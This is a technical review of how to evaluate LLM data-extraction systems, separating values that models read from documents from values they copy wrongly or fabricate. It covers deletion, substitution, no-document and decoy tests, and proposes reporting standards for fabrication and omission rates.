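| Groups | 33.6% / 95.7% | 28.4% / 97.8% |
| Vulnerabilities | 6.2% / 85.5% | 6.9% / 88.4% |
| Techniques | 29.7% / 80.6% | 17.4% / 80.6% |

Across the training and test reports combined, precision ranged from 3% to 34% and recall from 81% to 99%. The gap between precision and recall was far wider than in the medical studies. The stronger model did no better on vulnerabilities, with 5.7% precision and 89.9% recall.

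Qian first used a program to search the reports for the vulnerabilities that the models had wrongly listed. This search is fairly easy because each vulnerability has a standard identifier. For each of the three models, the program found a match in the reports for at least 99.7% of the wrong identifiers. It accepted loose matches, so the true number of invented identifiers may be slightly higher than the program's count.

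A sample of 360 values from the two low-cost models then went through three levels of annotation. Suppose a report describes a break-in through a flaw in an email program, and mentions that the same group exploited a browser flaw a year earlier. If a model returns both flaws, the annotators ask:

1. Does the value appear in the text? Both flaws do.
2. Does it belong to this event? The browser flaw doesn't.
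3. Is the relation right? The email flaw would fail here if the model linked it to the wrong group.

The sample deliberately included every unsupported value the program had found for these models, so Qian weighted the results to represent the full output.

| Annotators' verdict | Weighted share |
|---|---|
| In the report, but only as background | 65.6% |
| Part of the event, but not in the answer key | 19.9% |
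| Part of the event and in the answer key | 10.0% |
| In the answer key, but not part of the event | 2.7% |
| No support in the report | 1.2% |
| Unresolved | 0.4% |
| Part of the event, but with the wrong relation | 0.2% |

Qian describes these as shares of the false positives, but 12.7% of the total matched the answer key. Without those matches, background mentions make up about 75% of the false positives, values outside the key 23%, and unsupported values 1.4%. The conclusion that models rarely invented values holds either way.

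The annotators were language models from two companies whose models were not in the test. A third model settled 36 disagreements, and a rule settled 27 borderline cases against the model that had extracted the value. The annotators' kappa on whether a value belonged to the event was 0.79 without the borderline cases and 0.68 with them, against a target of 0.7. Qian plans a human check but has not yet done one.

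This matters little for invented vulnerabilities, because a text search can show whether an identifier appears in the report, but it matters more for separating background from event, which takes judgment. On a newer set of 30 reports, background mentions were again the largest group of errors, at 51.2%, but agreement between annotators was only 0.53 (kappa).

### How the scoring lowers precision

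The answer key lists only the main entities in each campaign, with at most two vulnerabilities per report, while the scoring counts every value the model returns. GLM returned an average of 15.1 vulnerabilities per test report. Even if two of them were always right, its precision would be only 2/15.1, or about 13%.

A broader answer key would raise the share of correct values, but not enough to make the output reliable. By the weighted shares, 12.7% of the values matched the key. If the key had listed everything the annotators judged part of the event, 29.9% would have matched, but most of the output would still have been background.

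The prompt may also have been too broad. In a separate experiment on 90 reports, Qian changed the schema to ask for the main entities. For groups, average F1 rose from 67.9% to 78.9% for DeepSeek and from 63.7% to 80.3% for GLM. For vulnerabilities, it rose by less than two points for either model. Limiting DeepSeek to three values raised its precision on vulnerabilities from 6.0% to 38.1%, but raised average F1 only from 21.9% to 22.6%. The limit shortened the lists without making the model much better at picking the right vulnerability.

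### What other error counts show

Researchers noticed soon after ChatGPT appeared that answer keys could be incomplete. In *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models*, a revised version of a 2023 paper, Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) sorted ChatGPT's extraction errors by hand into seven types. In most tests, omissions and "unannotated spans", pieces of the text that the human annotators had not marked, together made up more than 60% of the errors. Values that did not occur in the text were a separate, less common type. Han and colleagues saw the many unannotated spans as a reason to doubt the annotations as well as the model.

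*Kastor* (2025), a study of small models trained to extract facts, supports that doubt. An annotator judged that more than half of one model's false positives could count as discoveries, meaning correct facts missing from the answer key.

But some models invent values even when they have a document to copy from. *ConstructCIE* (2026) tested models on accounts of construction accidents. At most 3.7% of the Qwen models' errors were hallucinations, and about half were extractions of the wrong text. For Llama 3.2 3B, hallucinations made up 87.4% of errors with one extraction strategy and 28.8% with another. The rate of invention therefore depends on the model and the extraction method as well as the type of document.

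The split between copied and invented values works less well when a model has to choose a label from a fixed catalogue. In *CortexCTI*, Cheng, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a threat intelligence database and examined the mistakes of GPT-5.4 mini, the model that extracted its contents. Of 155 false positives for entities such as groups and malware, 38% had the wrong type, 29% had the wrong boundaries (for instance, because the model copied too many words), and 25% were spurious mentions.

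The model also had to match descriptions of attackers' behavior to a standard catalogue of techniques. In 54% of its 63 false positives on this task, it chose a sibling, parent or child of the correct technique. In 24% it should have abstained, and in 11% it labelled something the defenders did. These labels aren't copied text, but they are real catalogue entries, so the model didn't invent them either. Cheng and colleagues point out that their software checks would pass these errors, because the quoted passage exists in the report and the identifier exists in the catalogue. Someone has to read the passage to see that the two don't match.

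A model can also copy wrong values from its prompt. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (Kim, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models could find web addresses, domains, IP addresses and files in 634 malicious scripts. Attackers often disguise these values, so a model may have to decode them. When smaller models failed, they often returned the sample addresses from the prompt. These "prompt echoes" made up 53% of the false positives for an 80-billion-parameter Qwen coding model but only about 8% for a 480-billion-parameter one.

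The strongest models more often returned a damaged copy of the right value, such as "sports.ca" instead of "24sports.ca". As decoding became harder, they also returned a greater number of plausible addresses with no visible source. A developer can filter out prompt echoes by comparing the output with the prompt's examples, but these other errors are harder to spot. Simply searching the source text for each value won't solve the problem, because it would also reject correct values that the model had to decode.

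### Why other tests find near-total fabrication

Most of the models in PhantomFill invented answers in nearly every trial, while those in Qian's audit invented almost nothing. Much of the difference comes from the inputs. PhantomFill's inputs contained nothing to copy, whereas a long threat report may contain a dozen vulnerability identifiers, so a model can fill the field by copying one.

The two results also have different denominators. PhantomFill measures how often a model fills a field that has no answer. Qian's 1.2% is a share of all the values the models returned, most of them from reports with many values to copy. Suppose 10 of 100 reports mention no vulnerability, and a model copies 15 identifiers from each of the other 90 reports and invents one for each of the 10. Its fabrication rate on absent fields is 100%, but only 10 of its 1,360 values, or 0.7%, are invented.

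Qian's audit therefore supports the claim that errors in long, crowded reports are mostly problems of context. It doesn't show that the same models would leave a field blank if the report contained no plausible value for it. PhantomFill shows that many models would fill such a field, but it can't show how they would handle a document with many plausible but wrong values.

A model could fill the due-date field on the Leeds invoice by copying the one date it contains or by making the obvious guess of thirty days later. The closest evidence is Barali and Paudel's test of padded lists on real documents, where most of the extra entries were copied but a substantial minority were fabricated. Developers who work with short forms should expect both kinds of error.

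### Can confidence identify the wrong values?

If a model were less confident about its wrong values, a reviewer could check only the low-confidence ones. Qian tested two measures of confidence. One was the model's own rating from 0 to 100. The other was how often each value reappeared in five more runs of the extraction with some randomness.

The models' own ratings were nearly useless as probabilities. More than 97% of them fell between 80 and 100, while only 5% to 32% of the values were correct, depending on the model and field. Once Qian accounted for how often a value appeared in the report, DeepSeek's ratings were no longer related to correctness.

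Repeated sampling worked better. DeepSeek's precision on groups was 32.1% overall but 50.0% among the 30% of values that reappeared most often. In all six combinations of model and field, precision among the top 30% was at least 10 points higher than overall precision, which met the target Qian had set in advance. On the training reports, however, two of the six fell just short of that target.

For vulnerabilities, a reviewer who checked the top-ranked 20% of values would have found 96% of the correct ones. But precision near the top of the ranking was only 17% to 19%, so a reviewer would still need to check those values. In one ranked list of groups, 11 of the first 13 values were wrong.

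Repeated sampling can miss wrong values copied from the report, because the same background mention is there on every run and the model can copy it each time. Invented values don't come from the report's text, so they might vary more between runs, but the audit has too few of them to test this.

Qian also had the models check whether each value belonged to the event. DeepSeek approved 93.3% of the correct values and 92.5% of the wrong ones that appeared in the text, so its verdicts barely distinguished between them. GLM did better, approving 87.1% of the correct values and 50.1% of the wrong ones. A model that extracts a value that was mentioned but not used may make the same mistake when it checks one.

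### Sentences that overturn the answer

In a further test, Qian added one false or misleading sentence to each of 45 reports.

| Added sentence | Result | DeepSeek | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links a false vulnerability to the attack | Model returns it | 95.6% | 100% |
| Blames a false organization | Model accepts it | 73.3% | 95.6% |
| Retracts the true vulnerability | Model drops it | 34.1% | 76.2% |
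| Mentions a false vulnerability, marked as unrelated | Model returns it | 26.7% | 4.5% |

The models were about as confident in the false vulnerabilities as in the true ones, and the false ones reappeared in about 89% of repeated samples. Qian concludes that reviewers can use confidence to decide which vulnerabilities to check first, but not to determine which are real.

That conclusion is sound, but the first three rows don't show that the models misread anything. If a report links a vulnerability to the attack, an extraction model should return that vulnerability. Only outside evidence could reveal that the link is false.

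The last row is the most direct test of reading, because the sentence itself marks the vulnerability as unrelated. DeepSeek still returned it in more than a quarter of the reports, with an average confidence of 98 out of 100, while GLM rarely made this mistake. Qian did not run the test on GPT-6.1-Sol.

### Trust scores from a second model

Another approach is to have a separate model score each field. Goh and Mueller (2026) describe one such method, CONSTRUCT, in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*. Both work at Cleanlab, which developed it. The method sends the document, schema and output to a checking model five times, with a different prompt each time. Two prompts ask for a score for every field, two ask for a list of the fields that look wrong, and one asks only about the whole record. A listed field gets 0.1 and an unlisted one gets 0.9.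 The field's final score is the average of its results from the first four prompts.

One bad field makes the whole record wrong, so an ordinary average of the field scores could be misleading. For this part of the record's score, Goh and Mueller use the harmonic average of the n field scores:

S = n / (1/S₁ + 1/S₂ + … + 1/Sₙ).

If nine fields score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.86 but the harmonic average is 0.34.

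In one published example, a message mentioned a "sex education seminar", and GPT-4.1 mini copied "sex" into a field for a person's sex. CONSTRUCT gave that value a score of 0.05. In another, the same model invented an insured object with the identifier OBJ-000001 for an insurance claim that had none, and CONSTRUCT gave the field 0.25. CONSTRUCT can therefore catch both types of error, but these examples don't show how often it does.

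In tests with five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, CONSTRUCT had a higher AUROC for whole records than the other methods on all four datasets. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a lower score than a randomly chosen correct one. CONSTRUCT also beat the other methods at scoring individual fields.

There are reasons for caution beyond the commercial interest. Goh and Mueller also prepared the datasets, though with good reason, as they had found many mistakes in the public ones. The competing method asked a model to judge qualities such as helpfulness, depth and creativity, which have little to do with whether an invoice number is right. A prompt that asked only about accuracy might have narrowed the gap.

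Field accuracy also looks better when most fields are empty. One dataset has 56 fields for types of personal information, and most are null in a typical record. A program that returned only nulls would get 52 of the 56 fields (93%) right in a printed example with four values. GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right in that dataset but only 46% of records completely right.

### Detectors trained on a model's internal activity

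Chao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Deep Dive*, look for signs of error inside the model that extracts the data. As a model writes a value, each of its layers produces a list of numbers known as a hidden state. Their system, ReDD, uses these in four steps:

1. It summarizes the hidden states for each value, layer by layer.
2. A small classifier for each layer estimates the probability that the value is wrong. The classifiers learn from 50 labelled examples.
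3. The system combines the estimates, using another 150 labelled examples to decide which combinations are safe to accept. The main version also treats disagreement between layers as a warning sign.
4. It sends the remaining values to a person or a stronger model for correction.

On long legal contracts, accuracy was 81.3% before any correction and 97.9% after correcting the values ReDD flagged. Choosing values by repeated sampling raised accuracy to only 82.1%, and choosing them by the model's stated confidence raised it to only 86.3%. ReDD also flagged 7.2% of the correct contract values, which would take a reviewer some time to check. On another dataset, reviewing 9.2% of the values gave 97.5% accuracy, and reviewing 31% gave 99.8%.

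These large gains suggest that a model's internal activity contains information about errors that is missing from its stated confidence. But the method needs access to hidden states, so it doesn't work with closed models such as GPT-5. It also needs new labelled examples for each query, although labels from a group of stronger models worked about as well as human ones.

Chao and colleagues also offer a statistical guarantee, but it doesn't ensure that the system catches errors. If the calibration examples resemble the new data, the system's set of possible verdicts ("correct", "wrong" or both) includes the true one with probability at least 1 − α, or 85% at the default α of 0.15. But the calibration formula counts correct and wrong values together. If 94% of the values are correct, a detector that accepted everything would give the true verdict 94% of the time and satisfy the guarantee without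 catching a single error. The evidence that ReDD catches errors therefore comes from the experiments.

Those experiments tell us little about absent fields. Chao and colleagues calculate accuracy as

1 − (missing cells + incorrect cells) / gold cells,

and they count only cells that have a value in the answer key, so a value invented for an absent field does not lower the score.

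## Which tests separate reading from guessing?

To find out whether a model read a value or guessed it, an evaluator can change the document and run the same schema again. If the evaluator changes the due date on an invoice, a model that read the date should return the new one, while a model that assumed a thirty-day payment term will still return the old one. The table shows five such tests on the Leeds invoice, with the sentence "Payment due 2 April 2026" added.

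| Test | Change to the invoice | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in absence | Write a matching invoice with no due date | Whether the model leaves an absent field empty |
| Deletion | Remove the sentence and nothing else | Whether the answer depends on that sentence |
| No document | Remove the whole invoice | How many values guessing alone gets right |
| Substitution | Change the date to 17 April | Whether the output changes with the text |
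| Near miss | Remove the sentence and add a delivery date | Whether the model copies the wrong date |

Few extraction studies have deleted the value from the source or run the model without a document, so most of the evidence on these two tests comes from question answering.

### Building the absence in

The evaluator writes two matching sets of documents, one that lacks a value and one that contains it. For the first set, null is certain to be the right answer. The model processes both sets with the same prompt and schema. The fabrication rate is how often it fills in the missing value in the first set, and the omission rate is how often it returns null in the second. Without the second set, a program that always returned null would get a perfect score.

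PhantomFill has such controls. Each social-media post also has a version with three replies that all lean the same way, where a definite sentiment is correct and an escape value is an error. A program generates the items, so, as Usman points out, anyone who suspects that a model was trained on them can make new ones.

Synthetic absence may be easier to notice than real absence. In the tickets without a transcript, the message reads "call audio not transcribed", which shows that the evidence is missing. An invoice without a due date contains no such notice. But synthetic absence can also be harder to handle, because a document with nothing to extract leaves the model with no true values to return.

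Real blanks avoid this problem. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026) tested models on handwritten forms and found that most left at least 85% of the empty fields empty. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, left 93% empty, a fabrication rate of 7%. That is far below most of the rates in PhantomFill, but the two tests used different models and tasks, so they don't show whether a visible blank box is easier to handle than the kind of absence PhantomFill tests.

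A test can also use whole documents that contain nothing relevant. In *Benchmarking commercial large language models for gene–disease–phenotype extraction*, Yin, Leung and colleagues gave their system 406 random articles unrelated to genetics or congenital heart disease, the subject of the extraction. The correct response was that there was nothing to extract. This tests whether a system can reject an irrelevant paper, which is probably easier than noticing that a relevant paper omits one detail.

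For relevant papers, people may disagree about what is absent. In *DTScribe*, Fiter, Portocarrero and Oakes (2026) extracted 21 characteristics from papers on digital twins, computer models that stay linked to a physical system. The three researchers independently judged which characteristics each of five papers contained, then settled their differences by majority vote. Before the vote, their agreement was substantial but far from complete, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.625. When absence is this uncertain, some of a model's apparent fabrications will be values that one of the raters would have accepted.

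Fabrication rates measured on synthetic documents are therefore more certain than those measured on real ones, but they describe artificial cases rather than the cases that matter. An evaluator who has both kinds of document can check whether the two rates are close before relying on the synthetic one.

### Deleting the evidence

A deletion test starts from real documents in which the model found the right value:

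1. Find the passage that supports the value and delete it.
2. In a second copy, delete an equally long passage that has no bearing on the value.
3. Run the schema on the original and on both copies.

If the model still outputs the value after the first deletion, it did not need the deleted passage to produce it. The second deletion is a control. If it changes the output as often as the first, the model may only be reacting to a shorter or damaged text.

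*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) gives an example in which one passage names Mara Lin as the founder of a museum and another gives her birthplace. If the second passage is removed, the founder's name is still correct, but the text no longer supports the birthplace. The study also rewords passages and inserts irrelevant ones, which should not change the answer.

Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, ran deletions with matched controls on four open-weight models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In their development data, the answer stayed the same after both deletions in 63% to 78% of pairs. Some of those answers may still have come from reading, because the benchmarks mark sentences that support an answer but may not be necessary for it.

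A stricter test used MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. MuSiQue supplies a second version of each text from which the question is officially unanswerable. When a model had answered a question correctly from the full text and also gave a usable answer from the second version, the second answer was still correct 18% to 22% of the time. The model probably remembered or guessed those answers, but an ordinary extraction benchmark would count them as successful readings.

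An answer that stays the same after the evidence is deleted may also be wrong. When the full text, the unanswerable text and a control of the same length all produced the same answer, that answer was correct only 15% to 29% of the time. The evaluator should therefore delete evidence only for values that were originally correct, or report the wrong ones separately.

The evaluator also has to work out the right answer for each edited document in advance. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) defines the remaining evidence as E₁ = E₀ \ R, where E₀ is the original evidence and R is the part withdrawn. The gold answers y₀ and y₁ follow from E₀ and E₁ respectively, and only some withdrawals make y₁ different from y₀. Withdrawing a statement differs from denying it. Removing "Payment due 2 April" leaves the invoice with no due date, but keeping that sentence and adding "Payment is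 not due on 2 April" makes the invoice contradict itself.

### Facts that appear more than once

The main objection to deletion is that the fact may also appear elsewhere in the document. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in long PDFs. In a test sample of 154 questions, 19.5% relied on a fact that the document repeated outside the passage the benchmark had marked. In a larger sample, the same was true of 14 of the 26 questions on financial reports, which restate figures in several tables.

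They then took questions that had such copies and that a model had answered correctly, and masked either the marked passage or every copy they knew of.

| Model | Answers that survive masking the marked passage | Answers that survive masking every known copy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% |

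Depending on the model, for 41% to 56% of these answers, masking one passage made no difference but masking all the copies did. An evaluator who deleted only the marked passage would have classified those answers as guesses, although they depended on the document.

The answers that survived every mask are harder to interpret. GPT-6.1 Sol may have known or guessed half of the values, or the AI model that did the annotation may have missed some copies. Two people checked 15 questions that the annotating model had labelled copy-free in each of two benchmarks, and they found copies in two of the 15 both times. The table also covers only 25 to 32 questions per model.

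Yuan and colleagues note that masking one passage shows whether the answer depends on that passage, while masking every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depends on the fact appearing anywhere in the source. If a report gives the same figure on pages 7 and 34, neither test shows which page the model took it from.

A model can also recover a deleted value that appears nowhere else in the document. If the evaluator deletes the total from an invoice but leaves the line items and the tax rate, the model can calculate the total. The evaluator needs to search for the value in other formats and for facts that imply it, and delete those too. This is practical for a two-page invoice but slow for an annual report.

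*DTScribe* includes something close to an accidental deletion test. In one setup, the models received only the passages that a search program had retrieved, instead of the whole paper. Accuracy at judging whether each characteristic was present fell by an average of 18.5%, and it fell most for some of the larger models. On one paper, gpt-oss-20b dropped from 96.2% to 41.7%, while the much smaller Ministral 3B dropped from 85.7% to 73.5%. Fiter and colleagues suggest that the larger models correctly reported that the retrieved passages lacked the information, while the smaller ones guessed. They didn't test this, but if they are right, the models whose accuracy fell furthest were reading more faithfully.

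### Running the schema with no document

In a no-document test, the model receives the schema and the prompt but no source text. The evaluator scores its output against the usual gold answers to see how many the model can supply from memory, general patterns or the wording of the schema.

When a model is tested without the source document, the prompt makes a large difference. A prompt that lets the model abstain tests whether it notices that it has nothing to read, while one that asks for a best guess tests how guessable the values are. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through long case files, screened its questions with the first kind. Three models attempted 1,604 questions without the files, with instructions to abstain if unsure, and the researchers flagged any question that at least two of them got right. This catches values that models are confident about, but it misses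 guesses that they withheld. A model that fills gaps when it has a document might make those guesses.

Other benchmarks have compared scores with and without the source. *MGAL* (2026) uses questions about long documents in several languages. *CoRA-Bench* (2026) tests programs that select which passages to give a model, and *HumanVQA* (2026) uses questions about images. In the *HumanVQA* runs without images, models that require an image received a plain grey picture.

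| Questions | Accuracy with the source | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| *MGAL* | 73% | 31% |
| *CoRA-Bench*, set of 500 | 31.1% | 15.0% |
| *CoRA-Bench*, set of 75 | 72.4% | 0% |
| *HumanVQA*, range across models | 57–94% | 49–60% |

The share of the score that guessing recovers therefore ranges from none to most, so an evaluator can't assume a typical figure. In *MGAL*, the model could still give the widely known target year for a malaria programme, 2030. But when asked how many obstacles a document listed, it answered "many" instead of two. Extraction fields should vary in the same way. A model can't guess an invoice number, but even a random choice from an enum of three values is right a third of the time.

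The evaluator must also decide what counts as part of the document. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) had four models predict whether cancer trials would be completed, a forecasting task rather than an extraction task. Given only a trial's registration number and title, every model scored within 0.016 of its AUROC with a much fuller record. A file name or heading left in the prompt could identify a document in the same way. Leaving it in on purpose tests whether the model remembers that document.

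*Priced Guidance* (2026) comes closest to running an extraction schema without a document. It gave Claude Opus 5 only the titles of research papers and asked for each paper's research problem, method, technical approach and findings. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for agreement with a summary of the real paper. The average was 87.9 for papers from November 2025 and 52.6 for those from December. Such a sharp drop in one month suggests that the model remembered many of the earlier papers. The December score suggests that the model can also infer a good deal from a title alone, although a score of 52.6 doesn't mean that 52.6% of the values were right.

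Studies of extraction from published papers could easily run this test. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) covers 536 papers and acknowledges that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.0 may have seen some of them in training, but says this can't be verified because OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data. Testing how many values the models can supply from the titles alone wouldn't require that data. The paper also argues that memory is unlikely to be the main reason for the accuracy, partly because the models scored worst on fields that require judgement, where memory would help least. But the same pattern would appear if memory had raised the scores on all the other fields.

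### Correcting recall for guessing

A no-document run makes it possible to estimate how much of a model's recall comes from reading. Let R be recall with the document and R₀ recall without it. Suppose the model reads a share r of the gold values correctly and guesses the rest, with the same success as when it had no document. Then

R = r + (1 − r)R₀,

and solving for r gives

chance-corrected recall = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀).

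This formula adapts the correction for chance in Cohen's kappa. If recall is 93% with the document and 40% without it, the corrected figure is (0.93 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 88%. Applying the same formula to *MGAL*'s accuracy of 73% gives 61%.

The formula assumes that the values a model fails to read are as easy to guess as the others. That can be badly wrong when some fields are easier to guess than others. Suppose half the gold values are currencies and half are invoice numbers. A model enters GBP for every invoice, which is right 95% of the time with or without the document. It reads 90% of the invoice numbers correctly and can't guess any. Overall recall is 92.5% with the document and 47.5% without it, so corrected recall is 45/52.5, or 86%, but the model read only 45% of the values. The correction gives the right answers when calculated separately for each field: 0% for currency and 90%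 for invoice numbers.

Even without the assumption, we can conclude from the example with 93% and 40% that the model got at least 53% of the gold values right only when it had the document. The true share of values it read could be anywhere from 53% to 93%, because a model may well read a value that it could also have guessed.

The correction depends on an accurate R₀ from the no-document run. If the prompt lets the model abstain in that run, R₀ is too low and the corrected recall is too high. The formula also covers only fields that have a value, as ordinary recall does, so it can't replace a fabrication rate.

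### Changing the value in the text

In a substitution test, the evaluator replaces a true value in the document with a different one. A model that returns the new value used the text, while one that returns the old value relied on memory, a general pattern or some other part of the document. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) makes a similar comparison using documents of exactly the same length. For a question about the capital of France, one document states that it is Paris, another that it is Tokyo, and a third that the capital of Egypt is Cairo. An answer of "Tokyo" with the second document comes from the text, and an answer of "Paris" with the third comes from memory.

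*LastingBench* (2025) repairs benchmarks that models may have memorized. It finds the passages that matter for each question and rewrites them to contradict what the model learned in training.

A replacement can clash with the rest of the document. If an evaluator changes an invoice's total from 480 to 620 but leaves line items that add up to 480, a model that returns 480 may have read the items. MemoReason's templates, which Tighidet and colleagues built for the comparison of real and fictitious names described earlier, avoid such clashes. They made them in several steps:

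1. They marked every person, place, date, number and other entity in a real text, using 14 types. A replacement had to be of the same type, so that a person replaced a person.
2. They wrote rules to preserve the logic of the text. If fourteen casualties comprise nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Events stay in order, a plural noun needs a number of at least two, and nobody lives to 800.
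3. An AI agent proposed fictitious names, and the researchers checked that these didn't exist on Wikipedia or elsewhere on the web. Linked names, such as a place and the word for its inhabitants, changed together.
4. A solver chose new numbers and dates that satisfied all the rules.

The questions keep the same structure in every version, but only some of the answers change with the names and numbers. For each question, the researchers subtracted accuracy on the original from average accuracy on its ten fictitious versions. Comparing versions of the same question avoids a problem with an earlier benchmark, CofCa, which used different questions for its real and fictitious texts, so any gap in its scores could come from one set being harder.

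The templates are slow to make. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, but people had to correct almost half of the questions and answers, and the work took about two hours per document. The accuracy gap between the two versions can also be misleading, because a model that does badly on both may show hardly any gap. Tighidet and colleagues therefore report accuracy on each version alongside the gap.

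Substitution has a longer record in extraction than deletion. *Document-Level In-Context Few-Shot Relation Extraction via Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) replaced every entity in the CoNLL04 dataset with a random name that appears nowhere on the web. F1 fell only from 72.9% to 70.5%, so most of the relations the system extracted can't have come from memorized facts about those entities. Modarressi and colleagues later made a similar version of Re-DocRED, a set of annotated Wikipedia texts, and *MemLLM* (2024) used that version to train models to rely less on facts they have already learned.

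Invented names leave general patterns intact, so a model can still guess from those patterns. Detecting such guesses requires a new value that the pattern would not produce, such as a due date 45 days after the invoice instead of 30. Substitution also tests only fields that have a value in the source. A model could follow every change in the text and still invent a payment method when none appears.

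### Planting near misses

The fifth test adds a plausible wrong value to the document. Qian did this for threat reports by adding a sentence about an unrelated vulnerability. Kanouchi, Fukasawa and colleagues (2025) developed a more systematic version in the Japanese paper *LLM偽針混入テスト* ("LLM false-needle test").

In the common needle-in-a-haystack test, an evaluator hides a few facts (the needles) in a long text and checks whether the model finds them. The usual score is a form of recall, so irrelevant extra text in the model's answer doesn't lower it. The needles also tend to be unrelated to the surrounding text. One standard needle states that figs are an ingredient of the perfect pizza, which is easy to spot in a business document.

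Kanouchi and colleagues used transcripts of five demonstration sales meetings. They asked for every passage in which the customer described their own company's problems, or its budget. The procedure was:

1. Run the extraction prompt on the transcript up to three times, and remove every sentence that the model returns, so that answers already in the text don't confuse the scoring.
2. Insert one to three true needles and up to three decoys, in random order and at equal intervals.
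3. Ask the model to copy out all the matching passages as a JSON list, and to return an empty list if there are none.
4. Count an item as correct if it matches a needle or part of one, then calculate precision and recall.

In one needle about budgets, the customer says a lump sum would be difficult but a million yen a month would be fine. In one decoy, the salesperson offers free consulting with annual contracts above ten million yen. Both mention money, but only the first concerns the customer's budget.

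The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

| Inserted text | Decoys | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the meeting | No | 100.0% | 99.1% |
| Unrelated to the meeting | Yes | 93.0% | 99.5% |
| Related to the meeting | No | 91.5% | 99.3% |
| Related to the meeting | Yes | 73.5% | 96.0% |

Recall hardly changed, while precision fell by more than a quarter. Across all conditions, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash both had 96.1% recall, but Pro's precision was 72.9% and Flash's was 51.6%. A test scored on recall alone would have rated the two models equal. All four models in the study date from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the method still applies.

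Decoys lowered precision more than transcript length did. With no decoys, GPT-4o's precision fell from 98.4% on transcripts of 4,000 tokens to 90.5% on transcripts of 12,000. Adding three decoys to the shortest transcripts lowered it to 80.0%.

Precision was lowest, at 59.8%, with one needle and three decoys, compared with 84.1% with three of each. Kanouchi and colleagues think the model may keep looking for more items because the prompt says "all". But much of the difference arises because each wrong item lowers precision more when the list has fewer correct ones. If the model found nearly every needle, those figures correspond to about 0.67 wrong items per list with one needle and 0.57 with three.

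Every transcript in this test contained at least one needle, so the results don't show whether a model would return an empty list when only decoys were present. Combining the test with built-in absence would check this. The cleaning step removes both correct answers and sentences the model mistakes for answers, which may make the transcripts easier than untouched ones. Decoys also have to be clearly wrong, but "the customer's problems" is a vague category, and some of GPT-4o's errors were remarks that another reader might have accepted.

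### When inference is wanted

All these tests might seem to penalize a model for sensible inference. If the extraction rule is to infer the currency from the seller's country, a model should still return GBP for a UK seller after someone deletes the pound sign. An evaluator who expected null would wrongly mark that answer as an error.

An evaluator can test whether a model is inferring a value by changing the facts that the inference depends on. If the evaluator moves the joiner from Leeds to Lyon, the currency should change from GBP to EUR. If the evaluator removes the whole address, the currency should be null. A model that returns GBP for the original invoice and both altered versions isn't inferring the currency from the address.

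### A minimum report

Anyone who publishes extraction scores should report at least the share of absent fields, the fabrication and omission rates by field type, the results with and without an escape value, and an interval for each rate. The table shows an example for System A from the invented test, in which 400 of the 1,000 fields (40%) were absent. The split by field type and the results without an escape value are also invented.

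| Field type | With a value / absent | Omission rate | Fabrication rate, escape value | Fabrication rate, no escape value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enum | 200 / 100 | 5% (3–9%) | 6% (3–12%) | 100% (96–100%) |
| Date | 150 / 200 | 13% (9–20%) | 2% (1–5%) | 100% (98–100%) |
| Free text | 250 / 100 | 12% (9–17%) | 0% (0–4%) | 12% (7–20%) |

The overall fabrication rate of 2.5% would hide most of these differences. Enum fields are three times as likely as date fields to contain a value when they should be null, and both rates are low only because the schema includes an escape value. The table should also include omissions, because a system can lower its fabrication rate by leaving more fields blank.

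For scanned or handwritten documents, it is also useful to report separate rates for fields that are clear, hard to read and absent, as *RxScribe Bench* (2026) does for handwritten prescriptions from India. If a model leaves hard-to-read fields blank, its results on clear fields show whether it is being selective or leaves fields blank regardless of legibility.

Small samples need the intervals most. If a model fabricates nothing in n trials, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, is

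3.84 / (n + 3.84).

If a model fabricates nothing in 40 trials, the upper limit on its true fabrication rate is still 8.8%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 380 absent fields without a single fabrication. Both figures assume the fields are independent, which twenty blanks on one badly scanned form are not. Tighidet and colleagues handled this by resampling whole documents instead of single questions when they calculated their intervals, and the same method works for fields.
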